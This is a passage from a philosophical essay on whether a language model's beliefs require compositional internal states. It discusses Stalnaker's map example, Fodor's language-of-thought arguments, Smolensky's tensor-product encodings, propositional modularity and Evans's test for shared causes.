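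A user can have good evidence that a model believes something without having any view about its internal states, so steps 3 and 4 are correct as claims about evidence. But belief might still require compositional states, as water requires hydrogen. If it does, researchers could refute the attribution by showing that the model has no such states, even if its outputs were perfect.

Propositions have no parts, but it could still be that only systems with a certain internal structure can believe them. Similarly, the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres is a number, and numbers take up no space, but anything that has a height does. Fodor thought that belief does require such structure, for reasons that concern what thinkers can do rather than what they believe.

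### Angus and his map

In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) similarly distinguishes a believer's internal state from what we say about it when we attribute a belief. On his account, a state represents that P if, under normal conditions, it would carry the information that P. Roughly, a state carries that information when the believer is in it because P is true and would not have been in it otherwise. To be a belief, the state must also make its information available to guide the believer's actions, and Stalnaker states both conditions without referring to parts of the state.

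He then asks whether this changes if the objects of belief are structured. A structured proposition is like a recipe for working out when a sentence is true, and many different recipes can produce the same set of worlds. If people believe structured propositions, we might expect them to store information in that structured form.

Stalnaker's counterexample is Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. When he wants to travel from Edinburgh to the nearer of the two cities, he goes to Liverpool, and when asked whether he has this belief, he says "yes" without hesitation. Now suppose he answers by consulting a mental map on which London is farther from Edinburgh than Liverpool is. Nothing on the map has the structure of the English sentence that expresses his belief, but it would be absurd to conclude that he does not have it.

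A defender of inner sentences could say that Angus has the belief only implicitly, just as people believe that no aardvark weighs more than an aircraft carrier, though presumably they have never stored a sentence about it. On this view, an implicit belief is a disposition to form the right inner sentence when the question comes up. Stalnaker replies that we have no reason to think Angus must store such a sentence even when he answers the question. He has to process the English words, but the geographical information can remain in the map.

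The example shows that a believer's states need not have the structure of the sentence we use to attribute the belief, but not that they can lack parts altogether. A map has marks for Edinburgh, Liverpool and London, and Angus can reuse the Edinburgh mark when he thinks about Glasgow, so his states are compositional though not sentence-like. To show that a believer needs no such parts, one must defend a case more like alpha and beta.

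The same caution applies to Chalmers's remark that interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes "does not require a 'language of thought'". He rules out a need for inner sentences, but leaves open whether a system with attitudes needs recombinable parts of some other kind. He adds that a system can have attitudes even if beliefs and desires play no fundamental role in its architecture, and he thinks connectionist systems (networks of simple connected units) can have them. He refers readers to a 1989 paper by William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, who argued that in some networks every stored fact is spread over the same connections, so no separate state corresponds to each belief.

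Stalnaker also considers whether the structure in a belief attribution might describe how the believer would express the belief. This would explain why we hesitate to attribute a belief to someone who sincerely rejects the sentence we would use. But it would also mean that a creature unable to express itself has no beliefs. Stalnaker imagines solitary Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never meet another of their kind. They observe, calculate and form hypotheses without needing to communicate, and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs or something very similar.

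### Beliefs that are true in the same worlds

If propositions are sets of possible worlds, anyone who believes one mathematical truth believes them all. But a pupil can believe that seventeen is prime without believing that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees. This gives defenders of compositional states another argument, which is that perhaps the pupil has an inner representation of the first truth but not of the second. The two representations would differ because they would have different parts.

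Stalnaker thinks this gets the pupil's ignorance wrong. She seems to lack some information, and a difference in how she packages information would not explain that. He suggests that she lacks information about representations. Someone who doubts that all woodchucks are groundhogs, for example, does not know that the two words name the same animal. Similarly, the pupil does not know that a certain statement about triangles expresses a truth. That fact does vary from world to world, since the words could have meant something else.

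This seems less natural for mathematics, because people who speak different languages can share a mathematical belief. The ancient Greeks believed that the square root of two is irrational but did not know our numerals. Stalnaker replies that their statements may have shared a structure with ours, and that the common belief is about statements with that structure.

He also gives an example that makes the suggestion more plausible. Children in a community that counts in base eight use "ten" for eight and "one hundred" for sixty-four. One of them says, "Twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred." In our notation, this is 22 × 64 = 1,408. But it would be odd to say that the child believes that twenty-two times sixty-four is fourteen hundred and eight, because the calculation is trivial for the child. The belief seems to be partly about the notation.

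Stalnaker and Lewis also proposed that a person can have several separate bodies of belief. Lewis said he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions and did not put all three together.

Suppose one body of a student's beliefs leaves open only worlds 1 and 2, in which Paris is the capital of France, and another leaves open only worlds 1 and 3, in which Berlin is the capital of Germany. Suppose also that she believes a proposition if at least one of these bodies leaves open only worlds in which it is true. She then believes {1, 2} and {1, 3}, but not {1}, the proposition that Paris and Berlin are both capitals. She comes to believe it when she combines the two bodies and keeps only the world they share. On this account,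 people can learn something by reasoning even when they already have all the information they need.

Separate bodies of belief solve only part of the problem, however. Necessary truths hold in every possible world, including every world that any body of belief leaves open, so the student still believes every necessary truth. Stalnaker therefore also needs the idea that mathematical ignorance is about representations. A person's beliefs now come in pieces, but each piece is a complete picture of how things might be, unlike a part that stands for Paris.

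Structured propositions make the pupil easier to describe because they distinguish the truth about seventeen from the truth about triangles. But they don't imply that her states have parts corresponding to the parts of the propositions. She could have one unstructured state for each truth, and an interpreter could pair each state with a structured proposition based on what causes the state and what it leads her to do.

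### Turning the argument round

Lewis's argument might seem to support compositional states. When Ingrid is in Oslo, "The sun is shining" and "The sun is shining in Oslo" express the same proposition. A system that remembered only this proposition could not work out why adding "somewhere" changes what the first sentence expresses but not what the second does. To understand "It has been the case that the sun is shining", the system must also know what would have made "The sun is shining" true at earlier times. A system that understands such expressions must therefore keep track of more than propositions.

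To do this, the system needs to make more distinctions, but its states do not need parts. In the small model with two worlds and two places, a sentence can have any of sixteen semantic values. A system could have one unstructured state for each value, and a table with sixteen entries that specifies which state to enter when "somewhere" is added.

A table soon becomes impractical, because ten worlds and ten places give 100 indices and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible semantic values. A more compact system would have 100 switches, one for each combination of a world and a place, and would turn a switch on if the sentence is true there. To apply "somewhere", it would check each world's ten switches and, if any was on, turn on all ten. The system would represent every sentence with some combination of the same switches, so its states would be compositional at least in a broad sense.

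This is a good reason to expect compositional states in systems that process language, but it depends on how many things a system must represent and has little to do with Lewis's distinction. A language with only "not" and "and" and 100 possible worlds would also have 2¹⁰⁰ values to keep track of, and those values would be propositions.

The reason also concerns language processing rather than belief. Suppose Ingrid's hearer believes that it is sunny in Oslo, the proposition {w1}. To conclude that it is sunny somewhere, the proposition {w1, w2}, he needs only to recognise that the second set includes the first. He doesn't have to remember which sentence Ingrid used. Stalnaker likewise separates Angus's understanding of an English question from the map he uses to answer it. A system could have compositional states while it reads a sentence and then store what it learned in some other form.

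The two are harder to separate in a language model, because the same network reads the question and produces the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as people, reports strong evidence that models' internal states encode information about the syntactic and semantic structure of their inputs. But a state can encode information about structure without having that structure, just as a single flag can stand for a complicated message. Experiments on the network are needed to determine whether its states are compositional.

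### Fodor's priority argument

Fodor thought that composition could show whether thoughts get their contents from sentences or sentences get theirs from thoughts. Krempel (2019), in *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?*, sets out and criticises the argument he gave in *Language, Thought and Compositionality* (2001). It has four steps:

1. Either sentences derive their contents from thoughts, or thoughts derive theirs from sentences.
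2. Whichever has its content first must be compositional, because nothing else would explain how people can think or understand an unlimited number of new things.
3. Language is not compositional.
4. So thought is compositional and has its content first.

For step 3, Fodor relied on sentences such as "It is three o'clock". Someone who says this after lunch means that it is three in the afternoon where she is, but no word in the sentence stands for the afternoon or the place. Fodor held that a sentence is compositional only if its parts correspond to the parts of the thought it expresses, so by his standard this sentence is not compositional.

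One reply, using Lewis's distinction, is that the sentence's semantic value can be a function that returns true for an index if clocks at the index's place show three at its time. A grammar can build this function from the words, and the context then supplies the time and place, which gives the proposition the speaker expresses. So Fodor's example shows that the words do not spell out the proposition, but English may still have compositional semantic values. And if language and thought are both compositional, their compositionality can't show which of them has its content first.

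Krempel objects that Fodor's argument is circular. Fodor assumes that the content of a sentence is the content of the thought it expresses, and uses this to argue that language is not compositional. But someone who thinks that thoughts get their contents from sentences has no reason to judge the content of sentences by the content of thoughts. Krempel also points out that Fodor's case for a language of thought relied on an analogy with the compositional structure of English. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that it was "beyond any serious doubt" that English sentences must be compositional to a serious extent.

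In *Is Even Thought Compositional?* (2012), Lenny Clapp considered three arguments for the other half of Fodor's position, that thought is compositional even though language is not, and found none of them adequate. He concluded that anyone who accepts this kind of case against the compositionality of language should also give up the compositionality of thought. The two might go together because someone who glances at a clock and thinks that it is three may have no part of her mental state that stands for the afternoon or for the city she is in, since she has no need to distinguish them from other times of day or other cities.

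Step 1 leaves out positions on which neither side comes first in every case. In *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) argues that the contents of people's beliefs depend on what they perceive and how they are disposed to act, including their dispositions to use the sentences of their community's language. In an example from Stalnaker, someone hears that Balzac married in Berdichev, a town she had never heard of, and comes to believe this about Berdichev. If her informant had used "Berdichev" as a name for Novokuznetsk, the same internal state would have been a belief about Novokuznetsk. A public language therefore helps to determine what she believes, even if she stores the belief as a mark on a mental map.

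Even if Fodor's argument were sound, it would also be hard to apply to a language model. It would support the claim that a model has compositional thoughts only if the model's sentences got their contents from its own states. Those who compare language models to libraries say the contents come from the people who wrote the training text.

No preprint appears to apply Lewis's distinction between content and semantic value to language models, although a journal or book may contain such an argument. The four steps combine two literatures that address different questions. Lewis and his critics asked what a grammar has to assign to sentences. Researchers studying belief in language models usually ask what an internal representation must be like to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), for example, proposes conditions for this and leaves open whether any model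 meets them. Cappelen and Dever complain that research on how AI systems represent things has made almost no use of the last thirty years of philosophy of language. As a result, both sides have given little scrutiny to the step from propositions to internal states, where the argument is weakest.

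## Do thought and inference require internal states with recombinable parts?

Several arguments for recombinable inner parts start from the range of thoughts a thinker can have, what it takes to have a concept, or how beliefs cause actions. These arguments do not depend on what sentences mean.

### Sentences in the head

The language of thought hypothesis holds that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. William of Ockham worked out an early version around 1323, and Fodor revived it in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, Mentalese has words that combine into sentences, whose meaning depends on the words and their arrangement. To believe that whales are mammals is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box". The box stands for a functional role. A sentence in it serves as a premise in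 reasoning and combines with desires to produce actions.

Fodor thought almost everyone would agree that the content "P and Q" is complex in some way. His hypothesis was that the internal state of believing P and Q is also complex, and contains a part of the same type as the state of believing P.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), illustrate the difference between states with and without recombinable parts using two machines that infer A from "A and B". One machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The other is a network with separate nodes labelled "A and B", "A" and "B", in which activity in the first node excites the other two. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains "A", and the first machine responds to this structure. The network's nodes share no parts. The label "A and B" has parts, but only the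 theorist uses it, and the network would run the same way without it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a theory of the mind "Classical" if it claims that mental representations have parts that contribute to their meaning and that mental processes respond to this structure. They contrast such theories with connectionist ones.

### Productivity, systematicity and inference

People can think a vast number of new thoughts. This is called the productivity of thought. In *The Ontology of Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2007) estimate how many by counting 20-word sentences. If a speaker has on average ten options for each word, there are 10²⁰ such sentences, a billion times the number of neurons in a human brain. Margolis and Laurence argue that a finite mind can have so many thoughts only if it builds them from a limited stock of concepts.

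These numbers rule out a brain with one neuron for each thought, but they don't establish that thoughts have recombinable parts, because 67 neurons that can each be on or off already have more than 10²⁰ patterns of activity. It is harder to explain how a brain uses a new pattern correctly. Someone who reads for the first time about an otter in a lift draws sensible conclusions at once, although nobody has taught her what to do in that particular brain state. This is easy to understand if the state contains the parts she uses to think about otters and lifts on other occasions.

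Connectionists have doubted that human thought is productive without limit. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people can barely understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, since people easily follow a long sentence like the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they did not want their argument to depend on an unlimited capacity that no one exercises, so they relied mainly on systematicity.

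Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that thought doesn't either, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expect this to hold for animals too. It would be surprising if an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square above a triangle, but never one of a triangle above a square.

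Inference has a similar pattern. People who infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". If each premise is a node without parts, a network could make one of these inferences and not the other. It could even simplify only the premises it acquired on Tuesdays. The argument is then:

1. Thought is productive and systematic, and people who can make one inference can make others of the same form.
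2. This is a law about minds and not a coincidence.
3. The only adequate explanation is that mental representations have recombinable parts and that mental processes respond to them.
4. So thinkers have representations with recombinable parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic, but they object that an unsystematic one would be just as easy to build. The fact that minds are networks would therefore not explain why all minds are systematic. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. Their theory of the mind is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is not an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

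This argument infers what a creature's internal states are like from what best explains its abilities, so it applies only to creatures whose abilities need such an explanation. The organism with the detector states alpha and beta is not systematic, so the argument doesn't show that its states must have parts or that they cannot be beliefs. When Fodor and Pylyshyn say that minds with a few unrelated thoughts "can't happen", they mean that the evidence is against such minds, not that the idea is contradictory.

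Other philosophers explain systematicity without inner structure. David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick appealed to evolution, and Terence Horgan and John Tienson appealed to a creature's need to track objects whose properties keep changing. A language model's training could have a similar effect. A model that could continue a story in which Ana hires Ben but not one in which Ben hires Ana would predict text badly, and training would tend to correct this.

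Such explanations address why a system becomes systematic, but not what mechanism makes it systematic. Training might make a model systematic by giving its states recombinable parts. So the argument gives some reason to expect such parts in a model with a wide range of abilities, but the model could believe that Paris is the capital of France even without them.

### Structure spread over a network

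Paul Smolensky and others hold that a pattern of activity across a whole network can have constituents even if those constituents don't correspond to separate pieces of the pattern. They therefore deny that a language of thought is the only alternative to no structure at all.

Smolensky's method multiplies vectors for things by vectors for the roles they fill. To encode that John loves Mary, leaving the verb aside, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each of John's numbers by each number for the lover gives (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). Doing the same for Mary as the loved one gives (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6). The sum of the two is the network's state:

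(3, −1, 2, 1).

John and Mary both contribute to each of these four numbers, so no unit stands for John alone. But the network can still recover him. To find the lover, it multiplies each half of the state by the numbers for that role:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

The result is (1, 2), or John. The same calculation with the numbers for the loved one gives (3, 1), or Mary. If Mary loves John instead, the state is (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), and the same procedure gives Mary as the lover and John as the loved one.

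Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's states have constituents only "in an extended sense". In a Classical system, whenever a complex representation occurs, its constituents occur too. In Smolensky's state, the vector for John does not occur until something extracts it, and they argued that a constituent that does not occur can't cause anything. Chalmers and others answered that networks can carry out operations that depend on such structure without first extracting the constituents. In 1990, for example, Chalmers trained a network to turn encoded active sentences directly into encoded passive ones.

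*Systematicity* reports simulations in which two common types of network generalised less from structure than human subjects did, but networks based on tensor products, which Smolensky also uses, overcame this limitation.

Murat Aydede suggests that separate symbols are just one physical form that constituents can take. If so, Smolensky's networks show another way for the language of thought hypothesis to be true, rather than refuting it. The states are compositional in the sense that matters for belief attribution if the constituent for John makes the same contribution to many of them and systematically affects what the system does, even if nobody could separate it from the rest of the state.

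### Maps and missing sentences

In Stalnaker's example, Angus works out from a mental map which city is nearer. The map has recombinable parts but no inner sentences. David Armstrong, and later Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that beliefs in general are like maps. There is wide agreement that mammals navigate with inner maps, so this kind of representation does occur in nature.

Logically complex beliefs are difficult to represent with maps. A map can show Paris as the capital, but it is hard to see how it could show that either Paris or Lyon is the capital without showing which. The negation of a map is also not another map. Many cognitive scientists therefore accept several kinds of representation, with maps for navigation and something more like sentences for logical reasoning.

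Daniel Dennett's objection goes further, because his example has no inner item for the belief. A designer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Saying this helps an opponent predict the program's moves. The program explicitly represents many things, but none of them means that it should get its queen out early.

Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules for manipulating them. The chess program represents positions on the board, but its preference for early queen moves is implicit in how it operates. He also restricted his theory to core cases, in which a belief is an actual step in someone's thinking, and used the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The restriction leaves out implicit beliefs, such as most people's belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter.

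The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor wanted to identify states that resemble beliefs closely enough to be useful in psychology, not to analyse how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. This makes his position easier to defend, but it means that many ordinary attributions can be true without a matching inner sentence. A user who says that a model believes there are no elephants on Jupiter, for example, need not be claiming that the model has an inner sentence with that content.

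### From concepts to inner structure

Gareth Evans thought that a kind of systematicity was part of what it is to think with concepts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) he proposed the Generality Constraint, according to which someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G for every property G she has a concept of, and that *b* is F for every object *b* she can think about. For example, someone who can think that Paris is crowded, and who has the concepts of Lyon and of being expensive, must be able to think that Lyon is crowded and that Paris is expensive.

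Fodor and Pylyshyn present systematicity as a fact about minds that we discover and then explain, whereas Evans treats it as a condition on attributing conceptual thoughts. Andy Clark draws on this difference to reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, arguing that systematicity follows from the way we attribute thoughts. If we refuse to say that a creature thinks John loves the girl unless it can also think that the girl loves John, every thinker we recognise will be systematic. However, this reply doesn't explain how any creature meets the condition.

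Evans's constraint is about abilities, and he did not think it required inner sentences. He preferred to say that a thought is structured because having it exercises several abilities, each of which the thinker can also exercise in other thoughts. Martin Davies tried to close the gap between abilities and inner states in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991). He wanted to show without any experiments that a thinker must have a language of thought. With the concept of a capital as the example, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

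1. Believing that Paris is the capital of France requires the concept of a capital.
2. Having this concept involves making certain inferences because of their form, such as the inference from "*a* is the capital of *b*" to "*b* has a capital".
3. If a thinker makes these inferences because of their form, then they have a common cause, and she does not have a separate mechanism for France, Japan and Peru.
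4. A common mechanism must respond to something that the states of believing the various premises have in common, which is therefore present whenever the thinker uses the concept.
5. So the thinker's states have structure that corresponds to her concepts, as in a language of thought.

If the argument is sound, a thinker needs recombinable structure to have even one conceptual belief. Davies saw that this result is risky. Neuroscientists might discover that human brains have no such structure, which would mean that people do not have the thoughts they take themselves to have. Some readers will conclude that one of the premises is too strong, because it seems more certain that people believe things than that all their inferences about capitals have a common cause.

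A superficialist such as Schwitzgebel would reject the demand for a common cause. He would say that a creature that reliably drew the right conclusions about every country had the belief, even if it used a different mechanism for each one. Davies could answer that such a creature would be like someone who has memorised the answers to an exam. This comparison is convincing for a short list of questions, but less so for a creature that would also answer correctly about countries not yet founded. However, such a creature could hardly have a separate mechanism for each country.

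Even if the inferences have a common cause, Davies's reasoning supports shared structure in a broad sense rather than strings of inner symbols. In Smolensky's network, for example, one procedure finds the lover in every encoded sentence, although no separate piece of the state represents the lover. Davies's reasoning also applies only to thoughts that involve concepts. Evans himself allowed that perception can give a creature information without concepts, so someone who counts some such states as beliefs can accept Davies's conclusion and still attribute beliefs to simpler creatures.

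### Beliefs as separate causes

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. Suppose Alice went to her office wanting to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and believing she could do either there. We assume that there is a fact about which desire made her go, and that it could have been only her wish to talk to her assistant. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau might use his belief that the hotel is closed for the season, or his belief that the morning train no longer runs, to infer that the butler is lying. Even if he holds both beliefs, we think he may have used only one of them.

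People also seem to gain and lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that we ordinarily treat beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour. They call this *propositional modularity*.

They built Network A to show how a memory could lack this feature. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences about animals, such as "Dogs have fur", each encoded as a pattern across the input units. An output close to 1 meant "true" and an output close to 0 meant "false". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised to new sentences. After being trained on "Dogs have legs", it accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected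 "Cats have scales", though neither sentence about cats was in its training set.

Every answer depended on many of the same units and connections, and each connection helped to store many facts. Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of the network that represented the fact that dogs have fur. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more. Adding one sentence changed connections all over the network, so they could not point to any particular change as the new belief. Their argument has this form:

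1. If people have beliefs, then these are discrete states that can cause behaviour separately.
2. In networks like A and B, no discrete states correspond to the stored propositions.
3. So if human memory works like these networks, people do not have beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional and took no position on whether human memory works that way. This matters because the networks were tiny, and critics doubted that they could ever model human memory. For instance, people can learn where the car keys are from one remark, whereas Network A would need retraining. Other critics replied that the network might store the propositions separately in a way that is not obvious from its connections. Failing to see separate states in a table of connection strengths does not show that there are none.

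Dennett's chess program is a reason to doubt that every belief has to be a discrete state. But if we gave up the requirement entirely, it would be unclear what we mean by saying that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train. A more moderate position is that some explanations of behaviour assume separate causes, and would be false of a system without such causes, even if it had beliefs in a looser sense.

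Propositional modularity requires beliefs to be separate from one another, but it doesn't require each belief to have parts. The states alpha and beta satisfy it because they are discrete, carry information and could each cause behaviour, yet neither has any parts. So even if the argument shows that having any belief requires propositional modularity, it doesn't show that internal states must be compositional.

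### Two versions of the hypothesis

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum revived the language of thought hypothesis in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They identified six features of language-like representation and argued that these tend to occur together in many areas of psychology.

| Feature | What it means for a belief that Paris is the capital of France |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | There are distinct parts for Paris, France and being a capital |
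| Role-filler independence | The part for Paris is the same whatever role Paris has in the belief |
| Predicate-argument structure | Some parts ascribe a property or relation to what other parts stand for |
| Logical operators | Parts for "not", "or" and "if" can combine with the belief |
| Inferential promiscuity | The belief is available for many different inferences |
| Abstract conceptual content | The part for being a capital is not tied to how any capital looks |

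Their evidence includes studies of infants and animals that seem to reason by elimination. For example, an animal that knows food is in one of two cups may go straight to the second after seeing that the first is empty. This looks like inferring B from "A or B" and "not A", but the animal might instead have treated each cup as a possible hiding place and ruled one out.

In his commentary *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers argues that the language of thought hypothesis has two versions. On the representational version, thought involves representations with sentence-like structure. If someone judges that Biden is president and later that Biden is from Delaware, she uses the same representation of Biden in both judgements. On the computational version, these representations are also the basic items on which the mind computes. In a traditional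 computer program, the symbol for Biden is a single unit, and the program works by moving such symbols around. In most neural networks, a representation of Biden is spread over many units, and the computation happens among those units, below the level of representation.

Chalmers accepts the representational version and rejects the computational one. He thinks Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors defend only the version already widely accepted. He also suggests that large language models may combine structured representations of facts with computation below the symbolic level.

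This gives connectionists an answer to the charge that a structured network merely implements a language of thought. Chalmers points out that one algorithm implements another only if it is a more detailed version with the same inputs and outputs. The success of neural networks is strong evidence that no simpler symbolic algorithm would produce the same behaviour. A network can add, compare or transform whole patterns in ways that do not correspond to any operation on symbols.

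Chalmers's case for the representational version is less conclusive. He assumes that people judge that Biden is president by combining a representation of Biden with one of being president. Someone who thinks that beliefs could be like alpha and beta would deny this. Chalmers finds the assumption plausible for human beings. This is consistent with his denial elsewhere that propositional attitudes require a language of thought, since people could think with structured representations even if not every believer must have them.

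### Natural language as the medium of reasoning

If a language model reasons well, it may be because English gives it the recombinable parts it needs. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) holds that models can reason about so many subjects because natural language represents the world compactly and abstractly. The sentence "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a poor-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and the colour of the wall, which would usually be irrelevant to what the owner should do next. Leaving out such details makes predicting what follows from what much easier.

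Rothschild supported this explanation in 2025 by comparing different kinds of AI. He observed that only systems with extensive training on language were good at reasoning across many subjects, while systems for driving, recognising faces or playing board games excelled at narrower tasks. He accepted that a system trained only on video could refute his explanation by predicting how people and objects would behave in a wide range of scenes.

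Fodor argued that people can't learn a first language unless they already have a language of thought in which to form hypotheses about what the new words mean. Rothschild replies that this is wrong, because language models learn to reason in natural language without first having a language of thought. He also thinks there is little evidence that people are born with one general inner language. He says that even Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum suggest several smaller ones for different mental operations.

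Rothschild's reply is effective against the claim that a language of thought must come first. But a model might still develop one during training, because recombinable internal parts could be what allows it to learn from so much text. His account therefore helps explain why text is such good material to learn from, but doesn't settle what internal states a model develops from it.

When a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, the recombinable parts could be the words it writes, just as someone doing a long multiplication can keep the digits on paper. The model's internal states would then have less to store. But inside the network, the model still has to read the earlier steps and choose the next one. Fodor and Pylyshyn could again ask why a model that gets from "P and Q" to P in one step can do the same with any other pair of sentences.

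### Inference or association

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue from the way language models learn that, if the models think at all, they probably do so only by association. The thought of Paris may lead to the thought of France because the two have often occurred together, without any inference from one to the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether inference requires recombinable parts. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a transition between representations is an inference only if a rule built into the system produces it because of their structure. On this view, a creature without structured states could have associations but could not infer anything. Cameron Buckner's account is less demanding. He describes lions that do not usually hunt giraffes but have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. When a lioness judges that a new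 situation is similar to those earlier ones, Buckner counts this as a simple form of inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test that avoids choosing between such accounts. Suppose a fish dish once made someone ill, and its smell now makes him feel sick. Telling him that poison was to blame will not stop the nausea. Associations like this change only through *extinction*, in which the two things repeatedly occur apart, or *counterconditioning*, in which one of them acquires a new good or bad value. Inferences also respond to reasons. Under the test, a transition is probably associative if giving reasons cannot directly change it.

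They then consider four ways to change what a language model does:

- **More training on text.** A model that has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously" will stop if it reads enough text in which other words follow. They count this as extinction.
- **Training on human ratings.** Low ratings discourage a model from telling users that their questions are stupid. They count this as counterconditioning.
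- **Changing the settings.** A higher "temperature" makes the choice of the next token more random. This affects all of a model's transitions indiscriminately, so it does not reveal what kind they are.
- **Talking to the model.** A user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and it will respond appropriately.

The last of these looks like giving a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a reason can guide a thinker only if she believes it, that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, and that the weights do not change during a conversation. They also consider a weaker standard, which requires only that the remark redirect the model's attention. But they think such a shift is rational only if an inference controls it, so to apply this standard we would already need to know that models make inferences.

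The claim about weights is the weakest point in this argument. Gottlieb and colleagues count occurrent judgements as thoughts. Chalmers suggests that a model's activations would encode its occurrent judgements, and activations do change with every remark. Suppose a user says that Ana's embassy has moved from Paris to Lyon, and the model advises Ana to look for a flat in Lyon. The new information changes the conclusion in the way a reason would, even if the model retains nothing after the conversation ends. Someone with severe amnesia can also reason from what she has just heard.

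How a system acquires a transition is also a separate question from how the transition works. Teachers can use praise and blame to teach a child long division, but the child learns a procedure that applies to new numbers. Similarly, training that resembles conditioning could produce a mechanism that responds to the structure of its inputs. One would have to examine the mechanism to find out whether training has done this.

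Gottlieb and colleagues do not deny that models perform tasks for which people need inference. They point out that when a person sees something, her early visual system makes inferences, but we do not say that she has inferred what she sees. Similarly, a component of a language model might make inferences without the model itself inferring anything. This is coherent, but the line between a model and its components is harder to draw than the line between a person and her visual system.

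Gottlieb and colleagues include beliefs among the thoughts that association can connect, so even a purely associative mind could have beliefs. They add that association could also connect fully structured representations, whose structure would then have no influence on what the system thinks next. Such states would not be compositional by the definition used here, because their parts would make no systematic difference to what the system does.

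## Do language models have internal states that compose?

Two systems can give the same answer to every question even if only one has internal states with recombinable parts. Gareth Evans described such a case in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) and proposed a way to tell the two systems apart. Researchers can run a version of his test on a language model by changing its activations or weights.

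### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and the predicate F applies to whatever is bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each of which gives the truth conditions of one sentence. Another has 21. Ten of them give the references of the names, ten give the conditions under which the predicates apply, and the last makes a sentence true if its predicate applies to what its name refers to. Both theories assign the same truth conditions to all 100 sentences, so they fit equally well with how people use the sentences.

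Evans's solution, which Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains and criticises, was to treat the theories as descriptions of what causes a speaker's understanding. A speaker who fits the first theory has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. A speaker who fits the second has 20 states, one for each word. Any sentence involves two of these states, and each state contributes to her understanding of ten sentences. The two speakers would learn, forget and revise in different ways:

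| What happens to the speaker | With 20 word states | With 100 sentence states |
|---|---|---|
| She learns the 19 sentences that contain *a* or F | She understands all 100 | She understands 19 |
| She loses one state | She loses ten sentences | She loses one sentence |
| She finds out that *a* refers to Harry, not John | One change corrects ten sentences | She needs ten changes |

Wright agreed that evidence of this kind would be highly significant, but he doubted that it favoured the theory with 21 axioms, because one could keep the 100 axioms and add a separate claim that a single brain state helps explain the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. This objection matters for theories of meaning, but it does not undermine the test for shared causes.

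Wright also noticed that Evans's account had 20 states for 21 axioms, so no state corresponded to the rule for combining a name with a predicate. In Evans's language this hardly matters, because a name and a predicate fit together in only one way. But if the language had a verb like "loves", a speaker with one state each for John, Mary and loving would still need a way to keep track of who loves whom. Psychologists and AI researchers call this the binding problem.

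### The same test for a network

Researchers can change one of a language model's states and see which answers change with it. They cannot wait for the model to forget a word, because its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes this test from Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea.

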